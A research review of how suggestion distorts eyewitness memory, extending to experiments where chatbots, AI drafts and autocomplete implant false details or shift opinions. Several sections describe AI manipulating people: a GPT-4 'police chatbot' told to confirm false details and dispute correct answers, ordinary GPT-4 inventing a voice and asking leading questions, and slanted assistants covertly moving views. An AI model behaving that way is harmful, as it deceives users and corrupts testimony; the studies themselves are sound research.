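Suggestion can change how convincing a report sounds without changing its content. In 1998 Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield asked people who had watched a crime on video to pick the culprit from a line-up that did not include him, so every choice was wrong. They then told some of the witnesses, chosen at random, "Good, you identified the suspect." *Distorted Retrospective Eyewitness Reports as Functions of Feedback and Delay* (Wells, Olson and Charman, 2003) reports that, in this and later experiments, witnesses who received the compliment remembered having been more certain when they chose than witnesses who heard nothing. They also remembered a better view of the culprit, closer attention to him and a quicker decision. In some conditions the difference was more than a standard deviation. The US Supreme Court has told judges to consider certainty, view and attention,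 among other things, when deciding whether an identification is reliable.

Wells and Bradfield think witnesses don't store a record of how certain they were or how well they could see. When asked, they infer the answer from what they now know, for example "I must have had a good view, because I picked the right man." If so, witnesses who have already formed an opinion about their certainty and view should be harder to influence. In a 1999 experiment, Wells and Bradfield had witnesses think privately for three minutes about their certainty, view and attention before hearing the feedback, and its effect largely disappeared.

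Wells and colleagues expected a longer wait to give people time to do this thinking unprompted. They showed 253 students a one-minute video of a man dropping a large object down an air shaft, and again used a line-up without him. Some students received feedback at once and others 48 hours later. The delay made no difference to the feedback's effect. The effect also persisted when the researchers gave feedback at once and asked their questions two days later.

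*Postidentification Feedback Affects Real Eyewitnesses* extends the finding to 134 people who had seen real crimes and attended line-ups at a British identification suite. Before they learned the outcome, their answers to several questions about their memory reliably separated those who had picked the suspect from those who had picked a filler, a line-up member who was not a suspect. Learning the outcome changed their answers. *The confidence-accuracy relationship for lineup decisions holds for the Dutch identification procedure* explains that a witness's confidence straight after choosing can be a good guide to accuracy, so feedback spoils a useful measure.

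Repeated questioning can raise witnesses' confidence even if no one praises their answers. For *Repeated Postevent Questioning Can Lead to Elevated Levels of Eyewitness Confidence* (1996), John Shaw and Kimberley McClure questioned witnesses to a staged event several times over a period of weeks. The witnesses became more confident in answers they had given repeatedly, but not more accurate. A witness who recalls an answer easily because she has already given it four times can mistake that ease for a sign that she saw the event clearly.

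Repeating a question also strengthens any false detail it contains. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment by Mitchell and Zaragoza in which people watched a burglary and a police chase, then encountered false details once or three times. Three exposures produced more false memories than one, especially when the exposures took different forms. In the 1978 traffic-sign research, any mention of a sign, right or wrong, made people more confident. When the false mention came just before the test, people were more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

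### Recalling the event first

Chan, Thomas and Bulevich (2009), in *Recalling a Witnessed Event Increases Eyewitness Suggestibility*, found that recalling an event early made witnesses more susceptible to misinformation they heard later, even though recalling something usually strengthens the memory of it. They showed 36 students about 40 minutes of the television thriller *24*. Half then answered questions about 24 details, such as what the terrorist had used to knock out the flight attendant, while the rest played Tetris. Later everyone heard an eight-minute recap in which eight of those details were wrong. For example, the recap replaced the terrorist's hypodermic syringe with a chloroform rag.

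On the final test, students who had answered the early questions gave the false details about 20 percentage points more often than the Tetris players. Sixty older adults, averaging in their early seventies, showed a similar difference. Chan and colleagues call this a reversed testing effect, and later researchers call it retrieval-enhanced suggestibility.

To find out why, Chan and colleagues repeated the experiment with 48 students, telling them to write down everything they remembered for each question, whether or not they believed it. Those who had taken the early test recalled the false details 21 points more often, but recalled the true details about as often as the others (54% versus 52%). The early test therefore seems to have helped people learn the false version, perhaps because its questions drew their attention to the relevant parts of the recap. Chan and colleagues also suspect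 that recalling a memory makes it temporarily easier to disrupt. On this view, the early test strengthened memory of the true details but also exposed it to interference, and the two effects cancelled out.

Researchers have reproduced the finding many times, but it isn't stable enough to support a rule. *The effect of testing can increase or decrease misinformation susceptibility* reports that the direction of the effect depends on the delay, and the meta-analysis of 480 studies found no significant effect of early testing overall. Even if early recall makes a witness more suggestible, writing down her account before she opens a chatbot leaves a record of what she first said, a benefit that memory scores don't measure.

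### What films and word lists leave out

Researchers choose the film, so they know what happened and can count errors exactly. To produce errors, they plant false details that pilot tests have shown people will accept. The percentages therefore measure what happens when someone supplies a wrong detail, not how often a police officer, a friend or a chatbot does so. The delays are also shorter than those in court. *Telling a good story* notes that New York City took over 600 days on average to bring a case before a jury in 2016, and a witness may retell her story many times in that time.

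Most participants are students watching something that doesn't matter to them. The evidence so far gives little support to the idea that distress protects against suggestion, although many people believe that fear makes an event easier to remember accurately. In *Distress reactions and susceptibility to misinformation for an analogue trauma event*, the odds of a correct answer were still about twice as high for details the researchers had left alone as for those they had falsified. Loftus, Sutton and colleagues describe military personnel who went through a harsh 30-minute interrogation in training and later accepted false details about it, including who had questioned them. But even these people knew they were in an exercise, and none of them had to testify against a neighbour.

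Some memory research uses word lists instead of events. People who study a list containing "bed", "rest" and "dream" often remember "sleep", which was not on it. *False Memory ≠ False Memory* found that people who make this error are not especially prone to the misinformation effect. The review *Do cognitive abilities reduce eyewitness susceptibility to the misinformation effect?* also describes different kinds of false memory as very weakly correlated, so a good score on a list test is a poor reason to trust a witness.

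The measured rate of false memories also depends on what researchers count as a memory. In an experiment by Shaw and Porter, 70% of participants appeared to remember committing a crime in adolescence that never happened. Other researchers recoded the same accounts with stricter criteria and classed 26% as false memories and 43% as false beliefs. A false belief may do as much harm in court as a false memory, but the person who holds it might give it up more easily.

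### What an AI assistant has in common with these sources

Suggestion in these experiments generally had more effect when it came from a seemingly credible source or after a delay, when the false detail was plausible and peripheral, and when someone confirmed the witness's account. An assistant's confident writing and broad knowledge lend it some credibility, but the witness knows it did not see the accident. The misleading texts in the experiments usually came from a supposed eyewitness. A witness might therefore ignore a chatbot's claim that the light was red.

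A witness may be less careful with her own statement when the chatbot returns it with a change. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, Cochran and colleagues secretly altered the record of which suspect each participant had picked from a line-up. Of those who did not notice, 54% later changed their pick, and 57% of those changes matched the alteration, so about three in ten of the people who missed the alteration went along with it. Detection varies widely, though. When other researchers altered people's answers about their own past misconduct, the participants missed only about 10% of the changes.

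People often consult an assistant long after the event, because they tend to want help when they have to write a statement, not at the roadside. The 1978 experiments suggest that a false detail is more likely to mislead them by then. Across tests held between 20 minutes and a week after the slides, misled students chose correctly 46% of the time if the misleading question had come straight after the slides and 31.5% if it had come just before the test. Loftus, Miller and Burns thought that a weaker memory was easier to alter. But the late question was also fresher in the students' minds at the test, and the experiments couldn't show which explanation was right.

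Language models are good at producing plausible marginal details. Because they are trained to continue text, they tend to add what usually goes with a fast collision, much as Loftus and Palmer's students added broken glass. A witness is least able to catch such an addition where she paid little attention. *Taking the law into your hands* (Kalis, Dargue and Sweller, 2025), an experiment with 93 students, found that an interviewer's misleading gestures had less influence on those who had been told to watch the event closely. In *Does blatantly contradictory information reduce the misinformation effect?*, O'Donnell and Chan (2025) repeated Loftus's 1979 experiment, which had led psychologists to think that people would at least reject a blatant contradiction, but could not reproduce that resistance.

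An assistant can call a witness's account clear and consistent as often as she asks, and can put the same practice question to her ten times in an evening. But disagreeing with software is presumably easier than disagreeing with a friend. The compliment in Wells and Bradfield's experiments also raised the certainty of people who had reason to think the speaker knew who the suspect was. A chatbot doesn't know that, and its praise may raise a witness's certainty less if she keeps this in mind.

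## Experiments on chatbot interviews and AI-written accounts

Most misinformation experiments supply false details through a questionnaire, a written account or another person. In recent years, researchers have also used chatbots and AI-written texts. In one experiment, a chatbot that asked leading questions and confirmed false answers more than tripled the number of false details that witnesses accepted. In another, a chatbot that asked a set list of neutral questions and stored the replies helped witnesses recall almost 50% more.

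### A police chatbot that confirms false details

*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) seems to report the first experiment in which a language model questioned witnesses. (Samantha Chan is a different researcher from the Chan who studied early recall.) The team, which included Elizabeth Loftus, showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery in a shop. The participants then played Pac-Man for a few minutes. Next, 150 of them answered 25 yes-or-no questions in one of three formats, while the other 50 skipped the questions. Five of the questions contained a false detail. For example, one asked whether there was a security camera in front of the store where the robbers dropped off the car, although the robbers had come on foot.

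| Group | Between the video and the memory test | False details accepted that day, out of 5 | A week later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | No questions | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| Survey | 25 questions on an online form | 1.08 | 1.46 |
| Scripted chatbot | The same questions from a "police chatbot" that did not comment on the answers | 1.34 | 1.42 |
| Generative chatbot | The same questions from a "police chatbot", with GPT-4 commenting on the answers | 1.82 | 1.84 |

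The researchers instructed GPT-4 to treat a false answer to a misleading question as consistent with the evidence, and to tell anyone who contradicted the false detail that their answer did not fit the evidence or what most people had said. It also had to confirm the event in detail in about four out of five replies. When one participant agreed that there had been a camera, the chatbot replied that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle and perhaps their faces, and praised the participant's attention to detail. None of the robbers had a tattoo. When another participant was unsure whether any of them did, the chatbot replied that the answer did not match "the records we have", that a tattoo would have been easy to miss, and that few people had noticed it. This participant reported a tattoo on the memory test.

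Participants interviewed by the generative chatbot accepted an average of 1.82 of five false details, or 36.4%. Chan and colleagues describe this figure in some places as the share of responses and in others as the share of users who were misled. Only the first description matches the calculation, and the figure doesn't show how many people accepted at least one false detail. The chatbot didn't cause all of these errors, since the control group accepted 10.8% of the false details without any interview.

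Asking the questions through a chatbot instead of a form made no clear difference, because the gap between 1.08 and 1.34 could easily be chance. GPT-4's comments did make a difference, raising the figure from 1.34 to 1.82, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence for the headline difference from the control group. If the two chatbots were equally misleading, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about one time in 25.

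A week later, the generative chatbot's group accepted as many false details as before, but the control group accepted more, so the ratio between them fell from 3.4 to 1.8. The control group now accepted nearly as many as the survey group had at first, although nobody had interviewed its members. The memory test itself may have caused this increase. It asked, for example, whether they had seen a robber with a tattoo, and a week later some of them may have remembered that detail as part of the video. Chan and colleagues suggest that chatbots create unusually stable false memories, but it is also possible that most of the people who were going to accept these five details had done so on the first day.

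Chan and colleagues scored confidence in false memories from 0 to 3. The generative chatbot group averaged 1.02 on the same day and 1.12 a week later, compared with 0.48 and 0.68 in the control group. Part of this gap probably comes from the scoring. Every false memory scored at least 1, so the control group's average of 0.48 is possible only if people with no false memories counted as zero. This means the average rises when more people accept a false detail, even if nobody is surer of it.

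The team had predicted that factors such as age, gender and education would affect susceptibility, but none of these three did. People with little experience of chatbots accepted more false details, but so did people with a lot of experience of AI in general. How trustworthy people found the AI made no measurable difference.

All the witnesses encountered the same five false details, so the results also suggest how a shared interviewer can create agreement. If two witnesses each independently accept a given false detail with a probability of 0.108, the rate in the control group, both will report it about 1.2% of the time. At the generative chatbot's rate of 0.364, both will report it about 13% of the time, or about eleven times as often.

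Some of these people may have agreed with the chatbot without actually remembering a tattoo or a car. Wiechert and colleagues found that such compliance explains part of the ordinary misinformation effect, and a police chatbot that claims to have records puts more pressure on a witness than a form does. The participants still reported the false details a week later, without the chatbot, but they may have been repeating their earlier answers.

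As in the older experiments, the researchers planted the false details. GPT-4 confirmed them as instructed, so the results don't show how often an ordinary assistant would mislead a witness. The method also depends little on AI. In The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*, Loftus said that slipping a falsehood into a seemingly unrelated question is one of the most powerful ways to manipulate memory, whether a person or an AI does it.

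### The same subject in a summary and in a conversation

Much of the same team then compared conversation with plain text. In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), 180 people read an article and then either did nothing further, read an honest or misleading summary of it, or discussed it with an honest or misleading chatbot. *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation* (Hedrih, 2026) gives more detail. The articles were about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in Britain, and GPT-4o produced both the summaries and the conversations. The misleading versions mixed false points with true ones. Participants then answered 15 questions, five of them about the misinformation, on whether particular points had appeared in the article.

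People who had talked to the misleading chatbot recalled the most false points and the fewest true ones. The honest chatbot did not have this effect, so discussing the article with an AI was not harmful in itself. Pataranutaporn and colleagues report that the misleading summary increased false memories, but Hedrih describes the increase as too small to distinguish from chance. With only 36 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect.

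The misleading chatbot also made people less confident in what they correctly remembered. The police chatbot had not done this, perhaps because nothing prompted it to dispute correct answers to the 20 fair questions. If the loss of confidence also occurs in witnesses, a misleading conversation could make true testimony less convincing as well as add false testimony. However, a witness's lower confidence could also alert an investigator that something is wrong.

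Remembering an article differs from remembering an event, though, because a reader has few sights or sounds to help tell the article apart from a later text. The participants also took the test soon afterwards and had no personal stake in the answers.

Images and videos can also introduce false details. The MIT Media Lab describes another experiment by the group, in which 200 people looked at images and later saw them again, either unchanged or altered by AI. AI-generated videos of edited images produced about twice as many false recollections as the unedited images.

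### AI-written police reports

Police officers have begun to use software that drafts their incident reports from typed notes, a spoken interview or body-camera recordings. The Federation of American Scientists' *How to Safely Bring AI into Law Enforcement* explains that the officer must review the draft. How well this review protects against errors depends on whether a reader who already knows the facts will notice an error or come to believe it.

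In *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception* (*Journal of Applied Research in Memory and Cognition*, 2026), Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues had 432 people read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident. Twenty-four hours later, the participants read an AI-generated report of it that was either accurate or contained misinformation, then took memory tests and rated their perceptions of what had happened. The misinformation made their memories less accurate and influenced their view of the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police.

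Spearing and colleagues tested two safeguards: active error-monitoring (reading the report to find mistakes) and watching the body-camera footage. They call both largely effective in the journal article, but describe the protection as partial in their conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?*

Active error-monitoring is easy to implement, and it encourages the kind of checking that gives a reader's approval some value as evidence. But these participants could compare the report with an accurate summary they had read a day earlier. A witness who opens an AI-written draft four months after a collision would have less to compare it with, and someone who reviews ten drafts at the end of a shift might not search as hard as a participant whose only task was to find errors.

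Footage is a better check on a report than the reader's memory, but people don't always use it well. Discover Magazine describes an earlier experiment in which a falsified police report misled volunteers even though the video did not support it. Here too, people who identified with the police relied on the report more. Footage can also influence testimony. People who review body-camera video correct mistakes in their statements, but they also remove true details that the camera did not record, so their statements are no longer an independent check on the footage.

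Labeling a text as AI-written may help less than either safeguard. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* describes two experiments with a total of 1,223 participants. A misleading AI-generated article influenced people's reasoning whether the researchers attributed it to a human or to an AI. Warning people about AI-generated information beforehand lowered their general trust in it but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. A disclaimer had no effect either. Correcting the specific falsehoods afterwards did help. This fits the police-report result, since searching for errors also directs attention to particular claims rather than their source's reputation.

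The participants in the police-report experiment had read about the incident rather than experienced it. They were more like a prosecutor or supervisor who knows a case from the file than the officer who attended, whose own memories might help her recognise a false detail. People who oversee AI systems also often know incidents only from reading about them. For example, an engineer may learn about a failure from a colleague's notes and read an AI-written incident report the next day.

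### A chatbot that only asks

A chatbot can also take a witness's account before she encounters other sources of information. In England and Wales, police guidance recommends a brief first interview at or near the scene, but there may not be enough officers to question everyone. *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory* (Dando and Adam, 2025) reports a test of a chatbot as a substitute. ChatCharlie asks questions based on the police guidance and records the typed answers. It doesn't seem to use a language model, since Dando and Adam mention an AI version only as a future possibility.

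Ninety adults watched a one-minute video of a shop robbery. Within ten minutes, 30 of them gave a first account to a human interviewer, 30 gave one to ChatCharlie, and 30 gave none. A week later, the same person interviewed all 90 face to face, first letting them recall freely and then asking specific questions. The researchers checked the answers against a list of 111 details.

People who had used ChatCharlie recalled 56.7 correct details on average, compared with 52.5 for those who had spoken to a human interviewer and 38.2 for those who had given no early account. The chatbot group made slightly more errors than the group without an early account (6.6 versus 6.0), but the difference was not significant. These results support Dando and Adam's conclusion that the chatbot improved recall without adding errors.

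ChatCharlie compares less favourably with a human interviewer. People who first spoke to a human made 4.4 errors on average, and they made significantly fewer errors on the specific questions than either other group. The paper states that both early interviews reduced the number of details people invented outright, but its listed averages contradict this, at 0.73 with no early account, 0.87 after ChatCharlie and 1.63 after the human interview. All of these numbers are small compared with the gain of 18 correct details.

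ChatCharlie didn't inflate confidence either. Straight after the first account, its users rated their confidence in their recall at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 3.5 for people who had spoken to a human interviewer. A week later, the chatbot group's confidence had barely changed, while the human-interview group's had fallen. Dando and Adam suspect that the friendly conversation at the start of the human interviews had made people more confident. In this experiment, confidence did not predict accuracy.

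The researchers did not give participants any false information during the week between the interviews. In the earlier experiments with the television thriller *24*, recalling an event early made people more likely to adopt false details from a later recap. A witness who uses ChatCharlie at the roadside and then discusses the collision with an assistant that adds details might lose some of the benefit, though her first account would still be on file.

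### Adding, confirming and asking

These experiments used different materials, delays and tests, so their numbers are not directly comparable. False content increased false memories when it came in a survey question, a conversation or a police report, although the survey and the report involved no dialogue. The experiments did not find this harm when the system contributed no false content, as with ChatCharlie and the honest chatbot in the article experiment.

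The effect of confirmation is less clear. The police chatbot with GPT-4's comments did more damage than the scripted one, but the comments praised the witness, repeated the false detail, embellished it and contradicted anyone who disagreed. An embellishment about the robbers' vehicle adds more false content, so we can't tell from this experiment what a simple "that's right" would have done. GPT-4 also seems to have endorsed correct answers, yet witnesses in this group were no more confident in their true memories than those in the control group (2.26 and 2.28 out of 3). This is slight evidence against the idea that any praise from a chatbot makes witnesses surer, although people who are already fairly certain have less room to become surer.

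To isolate the effect of confirmation, researchers would need a chatbot that asks only fair questions and then approves whatever the witness says. The closest existing evidence comes from line-up studies, where a compliment from a human made witnesses more certain of a wrong choice.

Questioning a witness is safe only if the questions don't introduce anything the witness hasn't mentioned. The misleading survey in the police-chatbot experiment consisted entirely of questions, and it doubled the number of false details that people accepted. A developer could describe both that survey and ChatCharlie as systems that ask what happened and record the answer, so an investigator would need to read the questions to tell them apart.

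### Ordinary assistants

No other research group appears to have repeated the police-chatbot experiment directly. But two groups have used ordinary commercial models without instructing them to mislead anyone, which is closer to what witnesses would encounter.

In *Comparing the performance of a large language model and naive human interviewers*, Sun, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed 78 children aged six to eight a short video of an adult and a child together. For 40 of the children, an assistant typed each answer into ChatGPT and read out the next question it produced. University students without interview training questioned the other 38. ChatGPT and the students received nearly identical instructions, including to always try to use open questions. The study used the public ChatGPT website in 2023, when it ran the now outdated GPT-3.5.

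ChatGPT asked about 11 questions per child and the students about 23. The children gave roughly the same number of distinct correct details in both groups (8.5 with ChatGPT and 7.5 with the students), but fewer false details with ChatGPT. The number of false details per question did not differ significantly, so ChatGPT may have done better mainly because it asked fewer questions.

Despite its instructions, 63% of ChatGPT's questions were closed, calling for a yes or no or offering a choice of answers, compared with 58% of the students' questions. A closed question such as "Did he wear a hat?" introduces a detail before the child has mentioned it. Sun and colleagues classed only one of ChatGPT's 435 questions as fully open, although another 29% were "what", "when" or "how" questions, which they also count as good practice.

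In *Tell Me What I Missed* (Zhou, Gong and colleagues, 2026), 28 people watched a 36-second silent video of a confusing incident in a convenience store, waited 15 minutes, and then wrote witness statements with GPT-4. Thirteen used ordinary GPT-4 in any way they liked. The other 15 used a version with instructions, taken from an eyewitness-interview protocol, to ask open questions and avoid leading ones. An hour later, both groups answered about 24 of 50 factual questions correctly.

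Participants who had used ordinary GPT-4 were less sympathetic to the intruder in the video, averaging 8.2 compared with 10.0 in the other group, on a scale where lower scores meant less sympathy. This could be a chance result, because the study had so few participants and the groups did not differ significantly on the three other measures of how they interpreted the incident. Zhou and colleagues also had no group that wrote without GPT-4, so the two groups' equal recall does not show that either version left memory unchanged.

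Their interviews with the participants are more informative about how contamination might occur. One participant noticed that ordinary GPT-4 had added a voice to the account of the silent video, and had it removed. The participant suspected that GPT-4 had added other details too, but was not sure enough of what the video showed to correct them. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern among other participants, who rejected obvious inventions such as sounds or a fire but were uncertain about plausible errors in the number of people or the colour of their clothes.

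Ordinary GPT-4 also asked suggestive questions without being told to. One participant had described men entering the store and a bystander standing up to them. GPT-4 asked whether an accomplice had been acting as a lookout. The participant found such questions helpful because they pointed to things the participant had at first ignored. A detective might have good reasons to ask about a lookout, but GPT-4 had no evidence of one.

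Even the version that was supposed only to ask questions could seem to confirm an answer. One participant said that it encouraged people to speak and "didn't say I was wrong", and so "I just assumed that I was right for the moment". Other participants would use GPT-4 only for language, because it had not seen the video. For the same reason, the lack of an objection from it was no evidence that a statement was correct.

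## Experiments on drafting with AI and what writers later believe and remember

A witness who has just watched GPT-4 add a voice to her account of a silent video knows where that detail came from, but she may not remember its source a week later, after she has put it into her own words. Most experiments on writing with AI use ideas and opinions instead of witnessed events, but they can show what happens to a suggestion after a writer accepts it.

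### Remembering whose idea it was

Zindulka and colleagues tested whether people remember what came from a chatbot. They gave each participant eight problems and asked for five short ideas about each. Participants could use a chatbot running GPT-4.1 mini for only half the problems. They then wrote a sentence about each of their 40 ideas, again with the chatbot half the time. About a week later, they saw these sentences mixed with 20 they had not worked on. For each sentence they recognised, they said whether they had produced the idea and the sentence alone or with AI, and how sure they were.

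| Who had the idea | Who wrote the sentence | Correct about the idea's source | Correct about the sentence's source | Average confidence about the idea's source (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 |
| AI | Person | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80.0 |
| Person | AI | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.3 |
| AI | AI | 79.3% | 89.2% | 78.9 |

Zindulka and colleagues report the differences as changes in odds, meaning the probability of a correct answer divided by the probability of a wrong one. When people did all the work themselves, they named the idea's source correctly 92.4% of the time, which gives odds of about 12 to 1. When the AI had the idea and the person wrote it up, people were correct 37.7% of the time, which gives odds of about 0.6 to 1. These odds are 95% lower, but the share of correct answers was 59% lower, and people gave the wrong source about 62% of the time.

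When the person had the idea and the AI wrote the sentence, the odds of the person correctly remembering whose idea it was were 86% lower than when the person had done both. People were better at remembering who had written each sentence. Their odds of getting this right were 65% lower than for all-human work if only the idea had come from the AI, and 63% lower if only the sentence had, but they were still right about 80% of the time.

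Accuracy partly recovered when the AI did both steps, although people were then more likely to forget having worked on the item at all. People may have inferred the source as much as remembered it, since the test displayed the sentence but not the original idea, and 58% of participants mentioned writing style as a clue to the source. Someone who assumed that whoever wrote the sentence also had the idea would always be right when one source did both and always wrong when the sources differed, and the results lean toward that pattern.

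Zindulka and colleagues argue that memory must have contributed, because people in other experiments who try to spot AI-written text are right only 50% to 55% of the time. This argument is good for the sentences, which participants could see, but weaker for the ideas. The team also used a statistical model to separate memory from guessing, and estimated that people who recognised an item remembered the source of the sentence 62% of the time and the source of the idea 39% of the time. When they had forgotten, they tended to guess that the idea was their own and the sentence was the AI's.

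At the end, participants estimated how many sources they had named correctly. On average, they overestimated their scores by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. These figures are relative, so a person who scored 60% on ideas and was overconfident by the average amount would have guessed about 67%, not 72%. The confidence ratings for individual answers are more worrying, because people who had written up the AI's idea averaged 80 out of 100 in confidence about its source but were right only 38% of the time. In both mixed cases, people were no surer about the idea's source when they were right than when they were wrong.

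### Why an honest declaration can be wrong

Suppose a chatbot gives someone ten points for a report and she writes up each one herself. If her memory works like that of the participants in this experiment, a week later she will claim about six of the points as her own. If she instead comes up with the ten ideas and the chatbot writes the sentences, she will wrongly credit it with helping on three or four of the ideas. A declaration of AI use made from memory, such as one a court might require, can therefore understate or overstate the AI's contribution even when the writer is honest. Similarly, a red-team tester who asks an assistant why a system failed and writes up its explanation could later mistakenly present it as her own diagnosis.

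Dishonesty is hard to distinguish from forgetting, because people also leave out AI help that they remember. Zindulka and colleagues cite earlier research on the "AI ghostwriter effect", in which people felt little ownership of AI-generated text but still did not name the AI as an author.

The 38% figure probably exaggerates the problem for a simple declaration of AI use. A witness may remember that she opened ChatGPT even if she can't say which of 40 ideas it supplied. Fewer than one in ten participants guessed that the second session would test their memory of the first, whereas people who expect to make a declaration might pay more attention or keep the chat. But a declaration that the AI did not supply any content requires remembering where the ideas came from, which is the kind of memory that failed in the experiment.

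### Assistants that favour one side

A writer can lose track of where an argument came from and also come to agree with it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The others saw suggested continuations from GPT-3 whenever they paused, and hidden instructions made these suggestions either favourable to social media or critical of it.

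Each assistant roughly doubled the odds that a sentence would support its position. In a survey after the task, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant shifted opinion in the other direction, and both shifts were small, at about 0.2 standard deviations.

Haste explains only part of the effect on the posts. Participants took 11.5% of their sentences entirely from the assistant and wrote 63% without any suggested text. The assistant most influenced people who finished in under 160 seconds, but it also influenced those who took four to six minutes, which was plenty of time to write the required five sentences. Few people noticed the slant. Of those who already agreed with the assistant, 10% said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed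 with it.

Jakesch and colleagues waited until after the task to ask participants what they had believed before it, because they feared that people who gave an opinion first would feel bound to defend it. They had assigned the assistants at random, so the groups should have reported similar prior opinions, but the assistant also shifted these reports, by 14% of a standard deviation. This small difference suggests that some people misremembered their old opinion after forming a new one. Asking a rater afterwards what she thought before seeing an AI's verdict may therefore be a poor substitute for recording her opinion before she sees it.

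Sterling Williams-Ceci, with Jakesch and others, later ran two experiments with 2,582 people in total (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In the first, participants wrote about standardised testing in schools. Some received suggestions from GPT-3.5 that favoured testing, some read a list of the AI's arguments before writing, and some had neither. The suggestions moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale compared with writing unaided, and had more effect than the list.

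The comparison with the list helps separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of writing with the assistant. If the arguments alone explained the shift, reading the list should have changed opinions about as much. But people may read a suggestion more closely when it appears in the middle of their own sentence. Williams-Ceci also mentions that writers may bring their opinions into line with what they have written, infer their opinions from it, or find the suggested arguments easier to recall. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

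Dolan reports that opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested words. But Williams-Ceci told him that attitudes shifted "even including" these people, which could just mean that the average shifted with them included.

For the second experiment, the researchers recorded participants' opinions weeks in advance. Participants then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking, with suggestions from GPT-4 that leaned left or right depending on the topic. Their opinions moved towards the side the suggestions favoured, while the control group's did not. Most people who saw the slanted suggestions called the AI reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them.

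The researchers told some participants about the slant before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither approach reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning would work better if it appeared beside each suggestion. The experiments measured opinions only shortly after participants wrote, so the shift may fade.

Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, looked for the cause by showing 19 people replays of writing sessions they had just completed with an opinionated assistant. Many had started with their own ideas, but when a suggestion appeared after a second or two, they began to judge it instead of finishing their thought. "I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," one participant said. Writers usually accepted a suggestion if they broadly agreed with it, even if they would not have thought of it themselves.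 One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted criticisms because they "weren't wrong". The writers still felt in control because they could delete the text.

Whether a witness agrees with a suggested sentence is an even poorer test, because the sentence can be true of most collisions without describing anything she saw. One participant applied a better test and rejected a suggestion, explaining, "I don't have any personal experience of that".

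Bhat and colleagues also analysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. People wrote more about topics that had appeared in their suggestions, even after the researchers accounted for suggested text that people had accepted directly. Part of this link may exist because the assistant continued whatever the writer had begun, so someone already writing about loneliness would have seen more suggestions about it.

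All these experiments used deliberately slanted assistants, so they show how far an assistant can move people's opinions, but not how far an ordinary one does. An ordinary assistant might be less slanted, but if many people use it, it could move all their opinions in the same direction. Asking them again later without the assistant would not necessarily recover their earlier opinions.

### When editing changes the meaning

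A writer who wants to avoid suggestions might ask only for grammar corrections. Abdulhai and colleagues often make this sound riskier than their data indicate. Their main finding that models change the meaning even of essays they edit for grammar comes from prompts that also included an expert's comments on how to improve the essay. Advice about the argument could lead a model to change it. The edit that reversed a student's comparison of the pros and cons of self-driving cars also added a point about production costs, which may have been a response to such advice.

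The team repeated the test without the comments. By one measure of how much editing changed an essay's meaning, the change fell from 0.042 to 0.013 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.033 to 0.012 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The prompt for "minimal" edits told the models to rewrite the essay at a similar length, and it changed the meaning several times as much as the grammar prompt did.

Asking only for grammar corrections therefore seems much safer than asking for a rewrite. But a small average shift across an essay doesn't show that every sentence kept its meaning. Changing "amber" to "red", or deleting "I think", would barely affect the average but could still change the outcome of a case.

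In broader edits, all three models moved the essays towards support for self-driving cars. When the students revised their own drafts, the changes in meaning were small and went in different directions. The models also cut pronouns by 40% to 60%, whereas the students' revisions typically changed the frequency of any type of word by less than 5%. Cutting a pronoun from a witness statement can remove the reference to the person who saw the event, though the same cut may not matter in an essay.

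Writers don't always mind such changes. In the separate experiment on money and happiness, people who relied heavily on the chatbot found their essays less creative and less in their own voice than the unaided group did. Yet both groups were about equally satisfied with their essays.

Some writers correct an AI's mistakes. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, a 2026 experiment in which people edited AI drafts to match their own style, participants reported correcting facts in about 31% of the documents. One participant changed "Zoom" to "WhatsApp video call". The figure includes only errors that participants noticed, so it doesn't measure how many remained.

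### How readers see the writer

In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI assistance changes what readers conclude about a writer, which distances between texts don't show. They asked 1,501 British adults for their opinions on political proposals. Each gave a rating from 0 to 100, listed some reasons and wrote a paragraph. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then produced a paragraph from one of these, and the writer edited it until it reflected their opinion. About 10,000 readers rated the paragraphs without knowing that AI had been involved.

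With AI help, writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme and 7.8 points more confident on 100-point scales. The average change across 20 scales was largest, at about 10 points, when the AI had only a rating or a list of reasons to work from. It was still 6.0 points when the AI was given the writer's full paragraph and told to "improve" it.

Writers could edit the AI's paragraph, but they did so only 23% of the time, and mostly lightly. In a follow-up experiment with 669 people, some saw a pop-up warning that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme, among other effects. They edited no more often than people who saw no warning, and preferred the AI's text about as often. People may take more care over a signed statement than over a paid online task.

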